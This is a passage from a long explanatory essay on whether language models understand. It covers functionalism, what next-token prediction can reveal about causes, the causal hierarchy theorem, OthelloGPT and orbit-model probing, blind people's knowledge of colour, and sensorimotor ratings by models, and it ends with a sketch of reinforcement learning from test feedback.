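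A machine could probably meet this condition. Casto and colleagues treat GPT-2 as a clear example of a system with only shallow understanding. They think the closest artificial parallel to the brain is a language model connected to other components, such as a vision model or a physics simulator. They add that even models trained only on text can develop separate specialisations for language and for other kinds of thinking, and they leave open whether a machine needs add-on components.

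In the brain, the receiving systems count as non-linguistic because things other than language also activate them. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge pattern passes that test in a small way, since pictures of the bridge activate it too. But recognising a bridge requires much less than modelling a situation. A better test would be to find the parts of a model that track what the characters in a story believe, and check whether a silent video of the same events activates them. If it did, and disabling those parts made the model's answers about the written story worse, the model would be doing something like what Casto and colleagues describe.

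A functionalist may still ask why information has to pass from one system to another. If a single network both parsed a sentence and modelled the situation it described, the model would exist without any such transfer. Passing information between systems may just be how brains build such models. The proposal is also hard to test because, as Casto and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour.

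### Which organisation is enough?

Functionalists therefore have no agreed account of the organisation that understanding requires. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) states the general idea that cognition can emerge from very different systems "if they are arranged appropriately", and leaves cognitive scientists to work out what the arrangement is. Researchers already apply this idea to bees, octopuses and slime moulds, which have little structure in common. A requirement based too closely on human brains will exclude some of these organisms for no good reason, while a very loose one may include Block's machine.

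Different versions of functionalism can also lead to different conclusions about the same system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares what they imply about language agents, which use a language model to act and store some of their beliefs and plans as written sentences. If beliefs and desires are whatever plays the roles we ordinarily assume they play, these agents can have them, because developers designed the written sentences to play those roles. The same follows if having a belief means being disposed to behave and think in certain ways. But functionalists who take the relevant roles from the scientific study of human minds may deny that the agents have beliefs and desires, because their internal workings are so different from those of humans.

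The philosopher Grace Helton defends another disputed condition, that nobody has a belief unless she could revise it given strong evidence against it. A model can revise what it says during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't alter its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that it might therefore have passing beliefs that respond to evidence, along with stored representations that don't.

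If understanding depends on a model's present organisation, it is unclear what to say when its mechanisms conflict. Suppose all apples are vegetation and all vegetation is an institution. It follows that some apples are institutions. Models are less likely to accept this argument than a sensible one of the same form about fruit. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content override it. One functionalist could say that the model understands the logic because it has the circuit, and another that it doesn't because the circuit fails to control the answer. People also tend to reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions, and we don't conclude from this that they don't know what "all" and "some" mean.

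## How much about the source of a text can be learned from the text

A language model acquired most of whatever organisation it has by predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks this should lead to understanding. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes him as saying that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

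If he is right, the premise that reproducing a product does not reproduce its cause is incomplete, because predicting text differs from copying it. A photocopier already has the page it reproduces, but a predictor has to generate the next words of a page it has never seen, and for that it may need a model of whatever produced the page.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. He gives the example of a web page that lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and put the product first, but a predictor is given 8,633 and has to work out the factors. Similarly, a scientist writes down what her experiment found, while a predictor of her results section has to anticipate it. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting a particular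 person's next mistake takes a lot of knowledge about her. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

Readers objected that Yudkowsky's argument describes the task and not the trained network. A network that never learns to factor large numbers can still predict most of the web fairly well. One commenter added that people also face tasks that nobody does perfectly, so it is unfair to compare near-perfect prediction of text with getting by as an ordinary person. Yudkowsky's examples show that training can reward abilities beyond human ones, but not how far a given network has got. Current models have also had other kinds of training, so the argument covers only part of what they learn.

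### Tracking a coin that nobody can see

A small example shows what is right about Sutskever's argument. Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. You see only the results, and so far they are heads, heads, tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the first coin is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.0405 / 0.045 = 0.9

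The probability that the next toss is heads is therefore

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

To get this right every time, a predictor must keep something that varies with how probable each coin is. The number of heads minus the number of tails so far is enough, even without a label for the coin, because a lead of one head gives the first coin a probability of 0.9 whether there have been three tosses or 301. That count tracks the coin, so a predictor that learned to keep it from sequences of heads and tails would have learned something about a coin it never saw.

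A perfect predictor would learn nothing about what the coins are made of, or whether there are two coins or one machine with two settings, because neither affects the results. A predictor can do well, though not perfectly, while learning even less. Suppose it looks only at the last toss and gives a repeat a probability of 0.82, which is correct on average. Under the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, its average loss is about 0.47 per toss, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that ignores the past and about 0.33 for a perfect one that has seen many tosses. It therefore gets more than half of the possible improvement while remembering only one toss. Training rewards the remaining improvement, but whether a network achieves it is an empirical question.

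### What watching cannot settle

Even perfect prediction leaves some facts about causes open. Suppose a log records once a day whether a stove's warning light is on (X = 1) and whether its burner is hot (Y = 1). Each happens on half the days, and the two agree on 80% of days. Perhaps the light's circuit switches on the burner, so X causes Y. Perhaps heat switches on the light, so Y causes X. Both kinds of wiring can produce exactly this log:

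| | Burner hot | Burner cold |
|---|---|---|
| **Light on** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Light off** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If someone wires the light on by hand, the burner will be hot with probability 0.8 if the light controls the burner, but 0.5 if the heat controls the light, because forcing the light on then has no effect on the burner. Being able to predict the log perfectly would not determine which probability is correct, however many days the log covered.

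The *causal hierarchy theorem*, proved by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, says that this problem is nearly universal. The hierarchy comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three levels: what one would observe, what would happen if one intervened, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. According to the theorem, in almost every causal system, complete knowledge of one level leaves some question at the next level unanswered. ("Almost every" means that a system chosen at random would have probability zero of being an exception.)

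The light and the burner illustrate the gap between observing and intervening. A drug trial can illustrate the next gap, between knowing how an intervention changes overall results and knowing what would have happened to a particular patient without it. Suppose half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have recovered. The trial results would be the same either way, but only in the second case would a patient who died after taking the drug have lived without it.

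The theorem implies only that some questions stay open, and further assumptions can settle some of those. It also applies to any learner that only watches, including a child, but a child can also switch the light on and feel the air above the burner. The theorem is probably the best formal support for the route claim, since causal encounter gives a learner the kind of information that watching can't.

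However, text also includes reports of interventions, such as "I wired the light on and the burner stayed cold." A model that reads these reports doesn't intervene itself, but to predict them well it has to learn what happens when someone forces the light on, which it could never learn from a log of observations alone. Lab reports, repair forums and accounts of recipes that went wrong are full of such information.

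The escape is partial because it covers only the experiments that somebody has done and written up, and people often leave out the ones that failed. The model also has to learn that "I wired the light on" and "I noticed that the light was on" support different conclusions. If nobody has done the experiment that would settle a question, a reader can't do it. But the theorem doesn't require learners to do the experiments themselves, and chemists, for example, know the results of far more experiments than they have performed.

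Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, similarly follow the philosopher Alexander Bird in holding that existing knowledge can be evidence for further knowledge just as well as sensory contact can. They point out that people have spent centuries recording the results of experiments and research in writing. This is convincing for a reader who can already understand the writing, but Bender and Koller's doubt was about a learner that has to work out what the words mean from the same text.

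### Proofs about learning meaning from form

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) puts some of that doubt in mathematical form. It starts from the unit tests in Bender and Koller's discussion of program code. In its idealised version, a learner may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must use the answers to build representations of each expression that show which expressions are equal in which contexts.

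They proved that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a condition they call *strong transparency*. The method is simple:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order.
2. Take an expression, such as "2+2", and ask of each string in turn whether it has the same value.
3. Stop at the first yes, and use that string's place in the list as the representation.

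The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the original expression. The searches for "2+2" and "1+3" stop at the same string, so the learner gives both expressions the same representation. It can then identify them as equal without having been given the information that either equals four.

If values can change with context, the learner may fail. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small Python programs in which a function, leq(), checks whether a number n is less than M. The learner doesn't know M, which may be infinite. It can ask whether leq() is true when n is 10, or a million, and get yes each time, but M could still be just above the largest number it tried. The learner's representation of leq() has to be right for every n, so no finite number of questions is enough.

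This is weaker evidence against learning from text than it may seem. A learner that stopped asking at a million would be right about every n up to a million, which is good enough for most purposes. A learner that could run the programs but not look inside them would get the same yes-or-no answers and have the same difficulty. So the obstacle is the finite number of questions, not only the lack of contact with anything outside the text. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, but they expect its complexity, if anything, to make the task harder.

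A later proof is more favourable to models. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, showed that a perfect predictor of text contains enough information to tell whether one sentence *entails* another, meaning that the first can't be true unless the second is. The proof assumes that writers follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of communication. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) explains that such writers avoid sentences that are false, uninformative, redundant or needlessly long. Someone who has just written "The burner is red-hot" has little reason to add "The burner is hot". What writers leave unsaid after a sentence is therefore a clue to its meaning.

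Real writers repeat themselves, though, especially when explaining something or warning a child. The proof shows that facts about meaning can leave traces in word statistics, but it doesn't show that the traces in actual writing have the form it assumes. It is also possible to know that "red-hot" entails "hot" without knowing what heat is.

### A board inside a network

The theory does not establish what trained networks do. Researchers first studied this in games, where they know the exact hidden situation that the text comes from. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

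Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network on 20 million transcripts of random legal Othello games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network was given no information that the tokens stood for squares, that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another version was trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so it had not just memorised games.

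They then trained *probes*, which are small programs that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The best probe got the contents of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that a network's inner states contain the information, but the network might not be using it. Beckmann and Queloz point out that anything that learns to predict a complicated process will have some inner states that correlate with what happens in it.

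Li and colleagues tested whether the network used the information found by the probe. They altered the network's activity so that the probe read one disc as having a different state, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions from possible games, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The impossible positions are the better test because they could not have appeared in the network's training data.

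Simple linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, so the network at first seemed to represent the board in a complicated form. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked when they distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, which is how the network recorded them. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes this change from the earlier probes, which had distinguished black discs from white. A failed search may therefore mean only that researchers looked for their own description of the situation and the network used another.

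According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later studies found that the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

These results refute the claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. But Othello is a very favourable case, because the rules never change and a transcript records every move, which is enough to determine the whole board. Ordinary writing usually gives a much less complete record of what it describes. A sentence about a stove, for example, leaves out nearly everything about the kitchen.

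### Keeping track of what might be the case

When a text is consistent with several possibilities, as with the two coins, a good predictor has to take each of them into account. Shai and colleagues call the probabilities it should assign to them a *belief state*. They looked for belief states in transformers, the kind of network used in language models.

One of their examples is a source that repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random digit. Suppose you start reading at an unknown point in the pattern. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After "01", this is because the next digit must be the random one. After "10", it is because you don't know whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new pattern. But the digit after next is certain to be 0 after "01", while after "10" it will be 1 with probability 0.75. A network that kept only the information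 it needed to predict the next digit would lose this difference.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from sources with hidden states. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For one source, the theory predicted that the points would form a fractal. They found the same fractal in the network's activity, where it appeared gradually during training. It disappeared when they shuffled which point went with which sequence, so it wasn't just an artifact of their method.

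Another source had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same probabilities for the next token. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So training to predict the next token had led the network to represent information about later tokens as well.

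Those sequences were nothing like English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text that was closer to it. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote the text while software pushed the model's inner activity in one of eight unrelated directions. A hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, determined the direction. At each token, the variable had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states. A new network then learned only from about 102 million tokens of this text.

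A probe of the new network identified the current state correctly 57.7% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, and an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made would reach 76.2%. A network trained on text in which the variable jumped at random did nearly as well, at 52%, so most of this success came from recognising how each state affected the wording. But only the network trained on text in which the variable moved around a ring had learned the order of the states. Of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange eight states in a circle, the true order best fit its internal activity. Nothing else linked the eight directions, so the network must have learned the order from how the variable moved.

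Evidence from models trained on human writing is weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the larger model Gemma-2-9B for similar shapes and found 13 candidates. Five helped predict the next word in a way that no single feature could match, while none of three random groups of features did. But when Levinson altered the model's activity to test whether the shapes affected its output, the random groups did about as well as most of the candidates. Only one candidate did well on both tests, and it seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and nobody has a list of the hidden variables behind English to check the results against.

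Networks can also predict equally well with different internal organisation. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), networks predicted the steps of a walker that had to reach a fixed point on a grid after 20 steps. Transformers first computed the walker's position and the time, which is more information than predicting the next step requires, and then turned them into a prediction. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes one step at a time, predicted equally well without computing the position in a separate stage.

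### Orbits without gravity

The best-known evidence against Sutskever's argument comes from astronomy. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million solar systems simulated with Newton's laws. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned those laws.

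To find out, they gave it a little further training on a new task, which was to state the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

If the network had been using something like Newton's law, it should have needed few examples to answer well, but its answers were poor. Software that searched for the formula that best fitted them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the answers of a simple method that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

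Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models a planet's path and a few force values, and most of the models' predictions of the missing values were poor. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, though the models' training data certainly covered Newton's law.

Their results on Othello were mixed. When they trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. They concluded that the networks recover only enough of the board to find the legal moves. This conflicts less with the earlier experiments than it appears to, because an error rate of 1.7% per square means about one wrong square per board. Pretraining on moves did help with some new questions about the board. A pretrained transformer learned to identify which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy,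 compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed part of the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it encoded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

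Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by forces, and the network that modelled orbits as Kepler did made the better predictions. This poses a problem for Sutskever's view, because the best predictor had modelled the shape of the path but had modelled the force that produced it less precisely or not at all.

The reason is the same as with the light and the burner. For a planet that nothing disturbs, the ellipse and the force give the same next position. They give different positions if a passing star pulls the planet off course, but none of the training orbits included such a disturbance. A network that also had to predict disturbed orbits would have benefited more from learning about forces. However, Liu and colleagues found forces in their Newtonian network only with probes, which doesn't show that the network would have used them to answer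 a new question.

Kepler understood a good deal about orbits without knowing about gravity. A network that has found that orbits are elliptical may also understand something about how planets move, though it can't answer some of the questions that Newton could.

### From a model of the cause to understanding

A text has more than one cause that a network can model. Cookbook writers used to say that searing meat seals in the juices. This is false, but cooks believed it, so a network that predicts old cookbooks well has to model the belief. If its training text also includes experiments in which people weighed the meat, it can predict better by also modeling the meat and learning which kinds of writers make which claims. Li and colleagues saw a simple version of this. A network trained on random legal games relied mostly on the discs that made a move legal, while one trained on championship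 games also relied on many others, since good players consider the whole board.

Modelling a cause is also different from having it, as with Searle's simulated rainstorm. A network might model a cook's reasons for pulling her hand away without having any reasons of its own. That may not matter to someone who thinks understanding consists in having a good inner model. On that view, the Othello network understands something about the positions it tracks, at the level of particular facts about the state of the world. Someone who holds the necessity claim can accept every result about Othello and orbits and still deny that the network understands anything about those positions.

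The results weaken the route claim more. A network can acquire a working model of a board without ever encountering one, so encounter is not the only workable way to learn about such things. The route claim is most plausible for questions the text doesn't cover, such as those about interventions that nobody has tried, or that people have tried but not written about.

Evidence of understanding may be easier to collect from cases where the two predictors give sharply different probabilities. On most sequences of tosses, the predictor that remembers only the last toss looks fairly competent. But after heads, heads, tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.18, while a predictor that keeps track of the coin gives 0.82. A test made up of such cases can quickly tell the two apart, whereas a long test made up mostly of unbroken runs would reveal much less.

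## What people and models know about things they have never perceived

Adults who have been blind from birth can't perceive colour with any sense, so they depend on what other people say about it, much as a text-only model does for everything. If encountering a thing is the only workable way to come to understand it, as the route claim says, they should not understand colour. The philosopher John Locke expected this, and thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow while supposing that "yellow" meant their texture (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*).

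In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who already knew that physical things have colours and thoughts don't, and that people can detect colours only with their eyes.

### Remembering colours and reasoning about them

Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults born blind, 20 sighted adults, and another 35 sighted adults online. They gave the participants the names of animals, in Braille for those who were blind. The participants ranked the animals by size and height, and sorted 30 of the animals into groups by shape, skin texture and colour. They also picked the animal whose shape differed most in sets of three, and said whether each animal had fur, feathers, scales or bare skin.

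Blind and sighted participants sorted the animals similarly by shape (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and by texture (0.77), but much less similarly by colour (0.35). If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, we would expect closer agreement on colour, because it was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour groups with a word or two, such as "gray", while their descriptions of shapes were long and varied from person to person.

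The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they reasoned from what kind of animal each one was. Half of them said that hippos have fur, a sensible guess about a land mammal. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, but most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most blind participants also said that sharks have scales, as fish usually do, while most sighted ones said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so the blind participants' reasoning led more of them to the right answer.

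This kind of reasoning works poorly for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. But the disagreement about colour might also arise because people rarely mention the colours of animals, even though they easily could. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) analysed collections of text and argued that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours. If they are right, the colour results don't show that blind people make little use of descriptions. The judgement that hippos are furry still suggests that blind people go beyond the descriptions they hear.

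Kim, Bedny and two colleagues studied colour more closely in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind people often don't know what colour things usually are. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, mention a study in which only half the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while all the sighted ones did. But according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), blind people know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also judge that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars, because a stop sign's colour matters to its function.

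To check that the participants weren't just remembering facts about familiar objects, the researchers invented new ones, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand. They asked how likely it was that another object of the same kind would be the same colour. The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way* reports that blind and sighted participants made identical judgments.

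Many of these participants lacked the facts about colour but could still reason well about it. This is nearly the reverse of what Locke expected, which was that a blind person could learn the facts without understanding them. If understanding is a grasp of connections, the participants understand a good deal about colour. They still don't know what yellow looks like, which matters if understanding a colour requires the experience of seeing it.

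### Brains without sight and bodies without hands

Brain scans suggest that blind and sighted people can give the same answers about colour using partly different kinds of knowledge. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, found that a region in the left temporal lobe represents the colours of objects in both groups, while the visual cortex represents them only in sighted people. They concluded that people can have two forms of this knowledge, one from the senses and one from language and reasoning.

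Alfonso Caramazza, a co-author of that study, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red "the way you and I learn about quarks". Physicists know a lot about quarks without ever having seen one. So the second form of knowledge can support a great deal of understanding, at least in people who have learned about other things through their senses. The two forms may not be entirely separate in sighted people. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, a 2025 follow-up, argues that knowledge of objects in the visual cortex requires a connection with the language system.

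Some theories of *embodied simulation* predict a similar problem with actions. They hold that people understand a word like "kick" by partly activating the brain areas they would use to kick something. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott describes evidence that this activation happens and may contribute to understanding. For example, tapping your hands makes it harder to keep words for hand actions in mind. Trott also points out that it is unfair to hold models to a requirement for understanding that people don't meet either. If simulation is only a by-product of understanding, its absence in a model is little evidence that the model doesn't understand.

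People born without arms can't simulate hand actions in this way, because they have never been able to perform them. Gilles Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested whether such people have trouble recognising others' hand actions. Studies of this kind have found that they perceive and understand these actions as accurately and as fast as other people, according to *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*. In a later experiment, reported in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, participants born without arms again recognised mimed hand actions efficiently, but the researchers concluded that motor simulation does help in difficult conditions.

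People born with one hand do worse on at least one task, judging whether a pictured hand is a left or a right one. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020), they made more errors than either two-handed people or people who had lost a hand later. This fits the developmental view that missing a normal part of growing up should leave a detectable gap. But telling a left hand from a right one is very different from knowing what someone is doing with it. A person can understand what threading a needle involves without ever having done it, though all of these participants had been able to watch other people use their hands.

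### How closely models' ratings match people's

A text-only model has never seen or handled anything, so it might be expected to know least about the features of things that depend most on the senses and the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used existing surveys in which people had rated words on three kinds of feature:

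- general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is
- how strongly people experience it through each of six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body
- how strongly they experience it by acting with each of five parts of the body

They put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, using 4,442 words for the senses and actions and a slightly larger set for the general features. For each feature, they compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with each other. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on general features, they found no evidence that the model did worse. This was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on actions, and all six involved GPT-4.

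People find actions harder to rate too. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026) found that an individual's ratings correlated with other people's at about 0.64 on average for the senses, but only about 0.47 for actions. This can't fully explain why the models have difficulty with actions, because Xu and colleagues compared the models with people who disagreed in the same way.

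Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. People may rarely put movements into words, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Only the second supports the route claim. If the problem is that people rarely describe how a jar lid feels as it comes loose, a model could learn more about it from better descriptions.

The researchers also had to reword their questions. When they asked the model how much it experienced things through the senses, it replied that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience them instead. The results therefore show what a model knows about human experience, which it could know without having any such experience itself.

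### What pictures added

Xu and colleagues treated GPT-3.5 and PaLM as text-only models, and GPT-4 and Gemini as models that had also learned from images. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was larger for features that people associate more closely with sight. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage across features, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. Learning from images also seemed to help with touch, perhaps because things that look smooth often feel smooth.

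But the newer models differed from the older ones in more than their training on pictures. Compared with individual people, GPT-3.5's agreement on taste fell short by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4's by only 0.05. Training on pictures probably doesn't explain this improvement, because how strongly people taste a thing is almost unrelated to how strongly they see it. Something else about GPT-4, such as its size or its other training, probably helped too.

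Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how far language and sensory experience can be separated, since language may already contain a lot of sensory information. When a cookery writer says that a lemon made her wince, her readers learn something about how lemons taste. As models get better at extracting such information from text, pictures will add less to what they learn.

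### Newer models and what comes to mind

Those models date from 2023, but leading models from 2026 show some of the same weaknesses. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by having them rate 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better. In two small Gemma models examined more closely, agreement with people's ratings of sensory features was still well below the human level.

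The models did much worse at a freer task, in which they could list any properties or situations related to an abstract word such as "justice". Chlapanis and colleagues measured how much of each list concerned the senses and movement, inner states, social life, or associations between words. The best correlation with people was only 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did.

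The models probably differ from people less than these numbers suggest. The figure of 0.97 comes from comparing the averages of two groups, and one person's list would match a group's average less well. Ten answers from one model may be more like one person's answers than a group's. But individual quirks can't explain why the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

Models that had only been pretrained gave somewhat more humanlike lists, so part of the difference seems to come from later training rather than from a lack of experience.

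The lists don't measure understanding very directly. One person asked about justice may think of a courtroom and another of being cheated at cards, and both may understand it equally well. The ratings show that models have much of the information missing from their lists. A better test of understanding would be whether models use that information when a question requires it, such as why a fair verdict might still leave the victim angry.

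### One missing sense or no senses at all

The obvious objection to the studies of blind people is that blind people lack only sight. They have other senses, move around, and grow up with people who answer them. The participants may have known about the shapes of animals partly from handling toys or pets. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* looked for signs that touch substitutes for sight by asking blind and sighted people to rate how strongly they associated words with each sense. Gestures also suggest that touch matters. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people mimed as often as sighted people for objects that can be handled, but gestured less for animals.

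Touch can't explain what blind people know about colour, but other experience may still help. A blind child knows from experience that things can be warm or smell of soap, so she can think of colour as another such property, which other people detect with their eyes. She can ask which of her cups is red and use the answer. A text-only model has read about all these properties without experiencing any of them.

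The studies therefore refute a strict version of the route claim, that nobody can understand colour without encountering it. A learner may still need to encounter something. Harnad, for example, required direct experience only for a starting set of words. No study of people can test whether a learner could do without that set, because nobody learns a language without any senses.

Hauptman and colleagues compared blind people and models more directly. They asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both human groups and GPT-4 gave higher numbers for objects that are colourful for a reason, such as a book of fairy tales, than for objects that have no need to be, such as an instruction manual. The difference was about the same for all three. Across all the objects, the average correlation with a separate sighted group was 0.72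 for sighted participants and 0.59 for blind ones. GPT-4's correlation with each human group was about 0.5.

GPT-4's answers resembled people's slightly less than blind and sighted people's answers resembled each other. Its reasons are harder to interpret. A blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 also mentioned making the stories more engaging, but it began its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I’ve seen". It had never seen one, so at least that part of the explanation came from people who had. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about what colours are for or relies on its much larger memory.

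A fair comparison would also need a model with a known training history. Hauptman and colleagues describe their GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues classify a GPT-4 from about the same time as trained on images too. A model that accepts only text may still have learned from pictures. Human feedback complicates this further, because the people who rate a model's answers can usually see.

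The amount of language also matters. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A blind adult has heard a tiny fraction of that, so a model that matched her would not show that language alone is enough for someone who has heard as little as she has. A model that did worse might lack something other than direct experience, such as the expectations about objects and people that Tenenbaum thinks children are born with.

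Training the same network with and without a particular kind of experience would avoid some of these problems. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, using pictures taken before and after an action. All their networks saw the pictures and learned to predict a description of the action. Some also learned to predict one picture from the other, given the description. This extra training helped more with verbs than with nouns. It helped most with verbs like "open" and "slice", whose results show in the second picture, and less with verbs that describe how someone moves, which two still pictures hardly show.

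That experiment changed what the networks did with their pictures, but a similar one could remove the pictures to imitate blindness. Researchers could give two networks the same words, and give one of them sound, touch and movement as well. They could then ask both about objects that nobody has written about, such as spiky green gems. If only the network with sound, touch and movement reasoned about colour as blind adults do, that would be good evidence that some encounter with the world is needed, even for learning about things one can't perceive.

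## What changes when models act, get feedback and solve new problems

Pretraining rewards a model for writing what a person wrote, whether or not the person was right. Developers now also train models on tasks where a computer can check the result, so they learn from something other than people's words.

### From a failed test to a changed weight

Suppose the task is to write a program that checks whether a given year is a leap year. People often say that leap years come every four years, so the model's first program checks whether the year is divisible by 4. Software runs it on some test years. The program is right about 2023 and 2024, but it wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year. The software adds this result to the model's input, and the model writes a second program, which also requires any year divisible by 100 to be divisible by 400, and this one passes.

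No weight has changed yet. The model corrected itself by continuing a text that now included the failure. The weights change later, when training compares several attempts. Suppose the model makes eight, and two end in a working program. Those two score 1, the others score 0, and the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each attempt moves the weights in proportion to

(score − average score) × ∇ log P(attempt)

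Here P(attempt) is the probability the model gave to what it wrote, and ∇ log P(attempt) is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. Each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, so training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

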